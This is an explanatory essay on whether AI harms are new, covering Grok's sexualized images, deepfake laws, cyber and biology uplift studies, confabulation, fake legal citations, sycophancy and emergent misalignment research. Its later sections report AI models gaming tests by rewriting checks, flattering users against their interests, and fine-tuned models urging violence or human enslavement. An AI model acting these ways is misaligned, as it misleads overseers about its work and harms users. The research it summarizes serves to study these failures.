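Diberardino and colleagues give a philosophical reason for thinking the same. They distinguish harms from wrongs. A justified layoff harms the employee without wronging them, because a wrong is unjust treatment, which usually violates the victim's rights. Saying that someone was wronged therefore implies stronger duties than saying they were harmed, so writers who call a discriminatory score only an "algorithmic harm" may understate what the company owes. Some researchers who classify AI harms have deliberately returned to the old categories. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, built their scheme from more than 1,500 recorded incidents and drew their first definitions partly from human-rights charters,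 the oldest from 1948.

As a rough test, then, a heading is narrow enough to be useful if a court can use it to decide what to look for and whom to hold responsible. Discrimination and false accusation by a public body pass, but "setback to interests" does not. The continuity view is strong for every case in this section because each falls under a heading that passes. It is weaker where a heading exists but nothing in the case corresponds to one of its elements. Defamation fits the accountant's injury, for example, but no person at the chatbot company knew anything about him.

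Even when an existing law covers a harm, it may provide little remedy. Michigan's constitution already barred the state from taking people's property without due process, and claimants sued over MiDAS on that ground in 2015. By then the number of fraud findings had overwhelmed the hearings meant to correct them, and fewer people appealed than one would expect, partly because the procedure was confusing. The state agreed to settle for $20 million in 2022, seven years after the suit began.

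## The view that cheapness and scale make an old harm new

Some people take a position between the view that AI repeats old harms and the view that it creates new ones. They agree that the acts themselves are old, but argue that the skill, money or time required used to keep them rare. They say AI removes that limit, and that safeguards designed for a few cases, like Michigan's fraud hearings, are then overwhelmed and stop working.

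### Able people and willing people

Suppose 10,000 people in a country can forge a convincing nude photograph, and 0.1 percent of them are willing to do it to someone without consent. That makes 10 offenders. If an app then gives the same ability to 100 million people, and the same share are willing, there are 100,000 offenders, although nobody's motives have changed.

Faster production also lets each offender make more pictures. Someone with five free hours a week can make one picture a week if each takes five hours, and 600 if each takes 30 seconds.

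The example assumes that people who learned the skill and people who didn't are equally willing to misuse it. That is probably wrong, though it is hard to say in which direction. Some people learn a difficult skill because they want to misuse it, so the share of people willing to do so may fall as more people gain the ability. But someone who would never spend five hours on a malicious picture might spend 30 seconds on one after an argument. Only evidence of actual misuse can show whether the harm is as bad as the arithmetic suggests it could be.

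### The marginal risk method

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for collecting that evidence, based on the way security engineers analyze threats. They were writing about open models, which anyone can download and run. They wanted to know the marginal risk of these models compared with closed models and with older tools such as web search. The method has six steps, which they applied to altered intimate images:

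1. *Name the threat*, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who make sexual pictures of people they know or of public figures.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* People had long used Photoshop for this, and users of a single Telegram bot, built on earlier machine learning, had made over 100,000 sexualized images of women.
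3. *Describe the existing defenses.* Platforms can remove the pictures, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms. The software itself had already spread too widely for anyone to recall it.
4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* A user can train an open model further so that it depicts one particular person. Once that user shares the result, people with no editing skill can make pictures of her. There were already real cases with real victims.
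5. *Ask how easy new defenses would be.* Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. Platforms can still act against the specially trained versions and the pictures.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* One is that offenders can move to anonymous or encrypted services, whatever the large platforms do.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case but little in automated searches for software flaws. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies.

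The researchers who proposed the method acknowledge that it does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks and cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of. The choice of baseline can also mislead. If analysts compare each new model only with the previous one, five releases that each raise a risk by 20 percent will all look tolerable, although together they multiply it by about two and a half.

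### The Grok images

A much larger case followed on the social network X in the last days of 2025. Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner, Elon Musk's company xAI, had an account there. Users could ask it to alter photographs of real people with prompts such as "put her in a bikini", and it posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

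Three groups estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual. The reporters used two AI models to sort the images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023, took a random sample. AI Forensics published the third estimate in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Share |
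|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Anyone in a sexual pose, in revealing clothing including swimwear, or covered in suggestive fluid | 65% |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

The first two shares correspond to about 1.8 million and 3 million images. Much of the difference probably comes from the definitions, none of which requires a lack of consent. The Center's figure for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, the total could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, but the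 Center's definition is broader than many legal ones.

Even the lowest estimate is far above the earlier baseline. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, held 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023, depicting 3,800 people. Grok was posting about 43,000 sexualized images of women every five hours, though the comparison is rough because a video takes more work than a still picture. The victims included actresses and influencers, but others seemed to be ordinary users of X. When a convincing fake took hours to make, obscure people had some protection because few strangers would go to the trouble.

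Unlike pictures from open models, these all came from a service that one company controlled. On January 8, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week, X said the account would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues point out that neither restriction covered Grok's own app and website. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok kept making sexualized images of people even when the user said those people had not consented. According to reported internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

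### Laws against sexual deepfakes

The United States already had a law against such pictures, the Take It Down Act, which became law on May 19, 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). Platforms had another year before they had to remove such images, so that duty did not yet apply during the Grok episode. Since May 19, 2026, they have had to remove an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), the federal consumer protection agency, which enforces this duty. The penalty is $53,088 per violation (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026).

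The removal duty suits what people used to call revenge porn, in which a former partner posts a few real photographs, the victim finds and reports them, and the platform deletes every copy. It suits chatbot images less well, because a user can ask for the same woman in a slightly different pose. The new picture is not an identical copy, so she has to find and report that one as well. Making another picture takes a few seconds, less time than reporting one.

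The European Union's ban targets AI tools that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content without consent. It took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) explains that providers may not put an AI system on the European market unless it has adequate safeguards against making such material. The maximum penalty is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still available on the afternoon of the ban's first day. The ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October. A first-day count is little evidence of how well the ban will work, but it shows how much there is to enforce.

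Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X had filed three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. If that is right, the existing rules covered Grok but were not applied. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026.

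Britain also had a law in place, but enforcing it took far longer than the nine days in which Grok posted its millions of images. The communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X in January, and in October it was only at the stage of deciding whether X had broken its duties. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

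### Hacking

Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low for three main reasons. They knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model, attackers had already used other automatic tools for years, and defenders could run the same models on their own software and repair the flaws first. They stated that their judgment assumed defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools.

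In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected organizations its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that defenders would have a head start in securing their software. The program, called Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in usage credits. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence on how much difference the model had made. It separates two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw and writing an exploit (code or input that takes advantage of the flaw).

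The jump in the ability to write exploits was clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The model completed the whole attack on one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

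The gain in finding flaws was harder to judge. In April, 21 large organizations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 level, and in May they recorded 262 percent more. But these organizations were suddenly spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of free software, had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

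This result differs from the one Kapoor and colleagues had in 2024 and concerns a different skill. Finding flaws had already become easy for both attackers and defenders, but writing a working exploit had stayed difficult. This protected anyone who was slow to install repairs, since few people could turn a known flaw into an attack. Epoch AI expects that if models like this became widely available, organizations would have to repair flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

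### Biological misuse

Kapoor and colleagues, like NIST in 2024, cited studies in which language models gave little extra help with biological weapons. They added that information might not be the main obstacle. Two experiments with models from 2025 partly support this.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no biology experience difficult computer-based problems. With language models, the novices were about four times as accurate as with the internet alone. They beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. About 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The researchers conclude that more people can now get enough rare knowledge to attempt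 misuse, which applies the argument from able and willing people to biology.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested hands-on work instead. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory for eight weeks with or without access to language models. Both groups could use the internet, and neither had human guidance. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. On one basic task, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they gave up or ran out of time. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

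The two results are compatible. If AI lets four times as many people plan laboratory work, but only those who could already plan it can carry it out, the number of capable people stays the same. But so few people completed the laboratory sequence that the result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. The top of that range is worrying for a harm that could kill a great many people. The tested models are also more than a year old, so these trials cannot show that today's models add equally little in the laboratory.

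### Whether scale is only a difference of degree

Maner's objection to counting merely aggravated problems as unique also applies to the argument from scale. A million forged pictures are the same wrong repeated a million times. If numbers alone made a harm new, every rise in the crime rate would create a new kind of crime. A woman shown in one of the pictures suffers the same injury whether there are ten other victims or a million.

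The reply is that protections have a limited capacity. Suppose a police unit can investigate 50 forgery cases a year. With 10 offenders, it can investigate them all. With 100,000, each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being investigated. The offense and the law are unchanged, but the threat of punishment has almost disappeared, so some people it used to deter may start offending. A steady increase can therefore have a sudden effect. Kapoor and colleagues raise the possibility that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse could overwhelm the police in this way. The blogger thezvi makes a similar point about hacking in *Claude Mythos #3*, arguing that Mythos fit the trend, given its size and the time that had passed, but crossed a threshold beyond which its abilities were "quite scary".

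The reply is good, but it applies only where defenses can't grow along with the attacks. An email filter can block fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, so a flood of them need not overwhelm it. Software companies can use the same models as attackers, though they still have to install the repairs in time. A woman who has to report fake pictures one by one has no comparable help. A block inside Grok would protect her from any number of its users, but not from someone running an open model on a laptop.

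Scale is a reason to change who has the duty to act, even if the wrong itself is old. It made sense to concentrate on the forger when forgery took skill, but when a single service makes millions of pictures in nine days, its owner can prevent more of them than prosecutors can. This is the reasoning behind a ban on selling tools without safeguards.

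## Invented facts and emotional reliance as new failures

A scoring model harms people only through an institution that acts on the score. The program that underrated Black patients' needs harmed them only once a hospital used it to decide who got extra care. A chatbot's output goes directly to someone who may believe it and act on it, so the person harmed is often the user. This difference is the main argument that general-purpose models fail in ways a scoring system could not.

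The argument that these failures are new rests on confabulation, sycophancy and emotional reliance. A model confabulates when it makes up facts, such as the accountant's invented conviction. It is sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of the truth or their interests. Emotional reliance is a user's attachment to a chatbot that crowds out other people or obligations, or harms the user's own well-being.

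### Why training produces false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn.

A language model learns birthdays the way it learns everything else, by raising the probability of text like its training data. This works well for spelling, which follows patterns, but birthdays have no pattern. The words "was born on" nearly always come before a date, so the model learns to put a date there, even if the person is obscure and it has learned almost nothing about which date is correct.

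Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. Take a set of plausible statements, of which V are true and E are false. Anyone can turn a language model into a true-or-false classifier by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as false otherwise. Test that classifier on a mixture, half of it true statements from the training text and half false ones picked at random. Then

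share of the model's output that is false ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − V/E − δ.

The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between how often the model's output lies above the cut-off and how often the training text does. Training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a gap could lower its penalty just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

In the proof, true and false statements each make up half the test, so twice the error rate equals the share of false statements the classifier accepts plus the share of true ones it rejects. Every false statement it accepts has a probability above 1/E, so if it accepts a tenth of all the false statements, the model must produce those more than a tenth of the time. If it rejects a tenth of the true text, then in a calibrated model, statements below the cut-off also make up a tenth of the output. At most V of these are true, each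 with a probability of at most 1/E. True statements below the cut-off can therefore make up at most V/E of the output, and the rest of that tenth must be false.

For birthdays, V/E is 1/364, or about 0.3 percent. If a calibrated model gets 10 percent of the test wrong, at least 19.7 percent of the birthdays it states will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also give a rule of thumb that, for facts without a pattern, the error rate after the first stage of training should be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20 percent wrong.

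The proof applies to any model that fits its probabilities closely to a body of text, whether or not it predicts one word at a time. It does not show that confabulation is inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise printed "I don't know" would never confabulate, but it would be useless for most of what people ask chatbots to do.

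### Why grading rewards guessing

Developers try to reduce these errors in post-training, but the tests they use to compare models often reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on average if it guesses than if it says it doesn't know, even when the guess has only a 1 percent chance of being right.

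If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, a model with a probability p of being right can expect p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points from answering. This is more than the zero points for "I don't know" only when p is above 0.75. More generally, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above t.

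The effect on rankings can be large. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 25 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40, it scores 60, while the other, which always guesses, scores about 70 but makes about 30 false statements. With the 3-point penalty, the guesser would score about −20.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but an answer containing errors could still score higher. They propose that the main tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, much as some national exams do. This explanation makes the whole field responsible, which is convenient for OpenAI, where Kalai and two of the three co-authors worked. But a developer can reward "I don't know" in its own post-training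 and accept a lower place in the rankings.

### Invented cases in court

Courts have produced the best public record of confabulation, because a judge can look up every case a party cites. In 2023, P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, penalized two lawyers whose brief cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, calls the fake citation AI's best-known legal mistake.

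Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the HEC Paris business school, keeps a public database of such decisions. It held 712 in late December 2025, and courts had written about 90 percent of them that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, the total had tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill. A separate tracker for the United Kingdom, described in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in late October.

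Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, plus a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. It therefore misses every fake citation that no judge noticed or wrote about. Its growth also reflects more people using chatbots and more judges checking for chatbot mistakes, so it cannot show whether models now invent cases more or less often than they did in 2023.

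Hicks reports that most of the decisions involve people who represented themselves, often because they could not get a lawyer. Someone in that position may have no other source of legal advice and may not know what a real citation looks like. Invented citations also harm the other side, whose lawyers have to search for cases that do not exist.

Connecting a model to a library of real cases does not guarantee correct answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools of this kind still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. Those rates describe older products.

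### Wrong answers about voting

Court records include only errors that somebody caught. To measure errors in ordinary answers, researchers have to test the systems directly. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned such a test before the US midterm elections of November 2026. It covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search, and used questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

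*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote in an October sample were wrong or out of date on some stated fact, and 5.9 percent could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or out of date in one in three answers on voting, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. In Spanish, 32 percent of voting questions led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

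These figures include errors other than confabulation, so they don't measure its rate. An outdated answer may repeat a web page that was correct two years earlier, and the same page can mislead a voter who finds it through a search engine. The Spanish gap is closer to the unequal service that critics of biased systems have long complained about.

People also ask about elections fairly rarely. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51 percent of US conversations in Claude's consumer app were about elections or voting, based on a week's sample of 250,000 conversations. A small share of a very large number of conversations can still involve many voters, but the test does not show how many people acted on a wrong answer.

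### How training on approval produces flattery

Confabulation occurs even when nobody wants it. Sycophancy, by contrast, gives users something many of them like, at least at first.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this gets into a model. In the last stage of post-training, the model produces several answers to a prompt, and reward signals score them. The developers then adjust the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals can measure whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by users, and how much each signal counts determines what behavior the model learns.

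Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A quality signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a user-approval signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20 percent of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. This can happen without the developers intending any flattery, and even though the quality signal still scores the candid answer higher.

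In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

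OpenAI's automatic tests before the release looked good, though none measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company sided with the users. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to do well on it. The episode is related to reward hacking, though milder.

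### Distress and reliance among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what percentage of users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted those percentages into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
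|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The numbers are rough, and some people fall into more than one row. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even an accurate detector may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 500 users in a million have symptoms of psychosis. A detector that finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags only 3 in every 10,000 of the rest will flag about 750 people, 300 of them in error.

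Even perfect counts would not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Any group of 800 million people includes many with psychosis or suicidal thoughts, and some of them will tell a chatbot about it. Loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot rather than result from using one. Losing a job or a partner can also cause both distress and heavy chatbot use. To show cause, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who did not use the chatbot or who used a different version of it.

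Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, published in March 2025. Participants who used ChatGPT more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it, and they socialized less. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, so the trial can support causal claims about the effects of those conditions. But participants largely chose how much time to spend, so the best-known result, about heavy use, is a correlation.

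Evidence on delusions is harder to interpret. In 2025, journalists described people whose false beliefs grew more elaborate over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. A transcript can show that the model endorsed a delusion, which is more than a doctor usually learns about a patient's conversations with friends, but not whether the person would have stayed well without the chatbot. It is plausible that some people would have, since a sycophantic model validates what users tell it, but we can't estimate how many from that alone.

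The GPT-4o episode might have helped answer this, because the same people used a less sycophantic model, then a more sycophantic one for a few days, and then the old one again. Comparing their distress before, during and after the change would come close to an experiment. OpenAI's account of the episode describes the model's behavior but not how its users fared.

On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the share of responses that met OpenAI's standards rose from 50 to 97 percent after an update to GPT-5. The update taught the model, for example, to encourage contact with other people. OpenAI set the standards and did the measuring, and the clinicians who helped it disagreed with one another about roughly a quarter of responses. The result is still relevant to the question of responsibility, because it shows that the model's behavior in these conversations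 depends on how the developer trains it.

### ELIZA, search engines and bad human advice

People have been getting attached to conversational software for about sixty years. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what the user typed and turned the user's sentences into questions. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

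ELIZA shows that reliance does not require an intelligent machine, but ELIZA could add very little to a conversation. If a user wrote that aircraft were stealing his thoughts, it could ask him why he believed that. A language model can invent the pilots' motives, a history of the thought-stealing program and an explanation of why his doctor is wrong. Weizenbaum could have read every reply pattern in ELIZA's script, but a language model can produce these details without anyone at OpenAI writing them in advance.

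Search engines are a better comparison for confabulation. They have always led people to false pages, but somebody wrote each page, and the reader can see whose it is and compare it with the next result. A chatbot can invent a court case that nobody ever wrote down. The errors have a different source, but that does not mean that people who use chatbots end up worse informed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an experiment in which language models were as useful as Google Search for learning about political issues, though other research suggests that people learn less deeply from a model's summaries. The researcher Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search to voters, but AI tools were becoming more accurate.

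People gave bad advice long before chatbots did. Friends flatter, quacks invent cures, and fortune-tellers profit from customers who keep coming back. Even the mechanism behind chatbot sycophancy has a fairly close precedent in social media feeds, which companies train on clicks. But instead of selecting from what other people have made, as a feed does, a chatbot writes its approval of one person's particular plan.

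Over a single weekend, an update to a chatbot can change the advice it gives to half a billion people who confide in it, which no flatterer or quack could do. A chatbot is also available all night, whereas a bad human adviser has limited hours. The adviser's clients may compare notes, but each chatbot user sees only one conversation.

The table applies the five senses of "new" to each failure.

| Sense of "new" | Confabulation | Sycophancy | Emotional reliance |
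|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | No | No | Mostly no |
| Cause | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Scale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof | Only where no record or easy check exists | Yes | Yes |
| Rule | Not for court filings | Unsettled | Unsettled |

Injury from emotional reliance is the hardest entry to defend as new, because neglected friendships, lost sleep and grief are all old injuries. But a person who loses an AI companion because a company retrained it overnight has suffered something difficult to describe without mentioning the machine. Johnson would call it a new species of grief, which seems about right.

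Invented facts, sycophancy and emotional reliance raise different problems of proof. A judge can expose an invented case in minutes, but a voter who was given a wrong deadline may have no copy of the answer. A single flattering reply looks like ordinary kindness, so sycophancy can be detected only by comparing many replies, most of which the company holds. A user who came to rely on a chatbot may have the complete transcript and still be unable to show that the chatbot caused the illness.

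Castel did not need a new rule to punish the two lawyers. The federal courts already required legal arguments to rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it, and Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" In 2026 one state amended its court rules to explicitly require anyone submitting a filing to verify that the authorities it cites exist. That requirement works because a lawyer or litigant signs the filing and is responsible for it. Nobody signs a private conversation with a chatbot, and lawsuits are now testing who should be responsible for such conversations.

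## Learned misconduct in models and agents as a new failure

Some researchers have found models that learn a fault in one task and then misbehave in unrelated ones. By contrast, a chatbot that learns to flatter people keeps flattering them, so the fault stays close to the training that produced it. A credit-scoring model can't carry a fault into unrelated tasks, because it only produces scores. If the finding holds up, it is probably the best candidate so far for a harm with a new cause.

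### Insecure code and hostile answers

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that teaching a model to write unsafe code had made it hostile in general. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, gave a fuller account. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they gave the finished model extra training. In each of the 6,000 training examples, a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80 percent of new coding tasks.

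The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model rated each answer for harm. About 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers counted as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. In some answers, the fine-tuned model wrote that AI should enslave humans. In one, it suggested that a user who complained about a husband hire a hitman. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

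Three comparison groups help explain why models trained on insecure code became broadly hostile. One group trained on similar tasks with secure code, and a second on examples of complying with harmful requests. Neither became broadly hostile, so neither extra training on code nor weaker safeguards can explain the effect. The third group trained on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it, for instance to teach a class. These models didn't become hostile either. The code was identical, so the difference must come from what the request implied about the assistant. When the user asked for insecure code, the assistant was being helpful by supplying it, rather than sabotaging the user by adding it unasked.

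One explanation is that a language model has learned to write like many kinds of people, and training it on insecure code makes it more likely to write like the malicious ones in any context. Other researchers have found a pattern of activity inside a model that resembles a "toxic persona". This training strengthens the pattern, which then appears when the model answers unrelated questions. Researchers still dispute the cause.

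Training data other than code can produce the same effect. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 number sequences that a model had written under instructions to be evil. They removed the instructions and left only the numbers, which often included 666 and 911. Misaligned answers appeared again, most often when a question had the same format as the training examples. The effect was stronger in more capable models, rising from nearly absent in weaker ones to about 50 percent in GPT-4.1.

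Betley and colleagues argue that this is a "qualitatively different failure mode" from earlier forms of misalignment, because the bad behavior is spread across subjects and serves no apparent goal. They also concede that their eight questions may not predict how much harm such a model would do in practice.

### How much of the effect is measurement

Later studies have reproduced emergent misalignment but disagree about its size and stability. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judge models and cut-offs, and got misalignment rates from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd material, and got rates of 5.9 percent with unpopular tastes in art and design and 4.5 percent with toilet humor. A reported rate of 5 percent may therefore mean only that the training data were unusual. A jump from 0 to 20 percent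 is harder to explain that way, especially when close comparison groups show no similar rise.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misconduct and prevent its return. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid improvement disappeared and the misconduct could return. They conclude that the effect is brittle and depends on superficial features of the data. This is a good reason to distrust claims that a little retraining fixes the problem, but it doesn't show that the problem is imaginary.

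*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents the most careful measurement so far. Its benchmark replaces the single misalignment rate with separate scores for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and leaves out questions on the same subject as the training data. The study covers eight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets. For twelve of the datasets, the researchers also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment, which supports the claim that the effect is real. But models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in quite different ways, which fits poorly with the idea that training simply turns on one evil character.

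### How a model learns to cheat on a test

No developer would sell an assistant it had deliberately trained to sabotage code. The practical worry is that ordinary training might accidentally have the same effect, most likely through reward hacking.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small example in which it is easy to see what reward hacking is. The model gets some numbers and a target, and has to combine the numbers to reach the target, using each number once. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, the answer is 3 × 7 + 5. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test that checks it. The model can edit both. Khalifa and colleagues define two rewards:

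- The proxy reward is 1 if the test reports success and 0 otherwise. Training uses this one.
- The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem and 0 otherwise. The model never receives it.

An attempt counts as reward hacking if it earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The model can do this by rewriting the test to always report success, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more likely, and an edited test scores as well as a correct sum, so training favors both.

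Only two of eight models learned to hack from this training alone. Khalifa and colleagues then repeated the training, but first gave the models about 15,600 examples of a stronger model's work. They had kept every example that passed the test, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2 percent of these turned out to be hacks. By the end of training, one model with 7 billion weights hacked more than 96 percent of the problems, while a Llama model of similar size still hardly hacked at all. The models that did learn to hack also hacked standard programming tests outside the number game.

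Developers also see learned misconduct when they train their own models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a commercial language model, describes early versions of the model that were given faulty programs to repair. In one attempt, the model installed a published version of the program and inspected its code instead of working from the bug report. The developers then had another agent search the training tasks for loopholes, and closed them until it could find no more.

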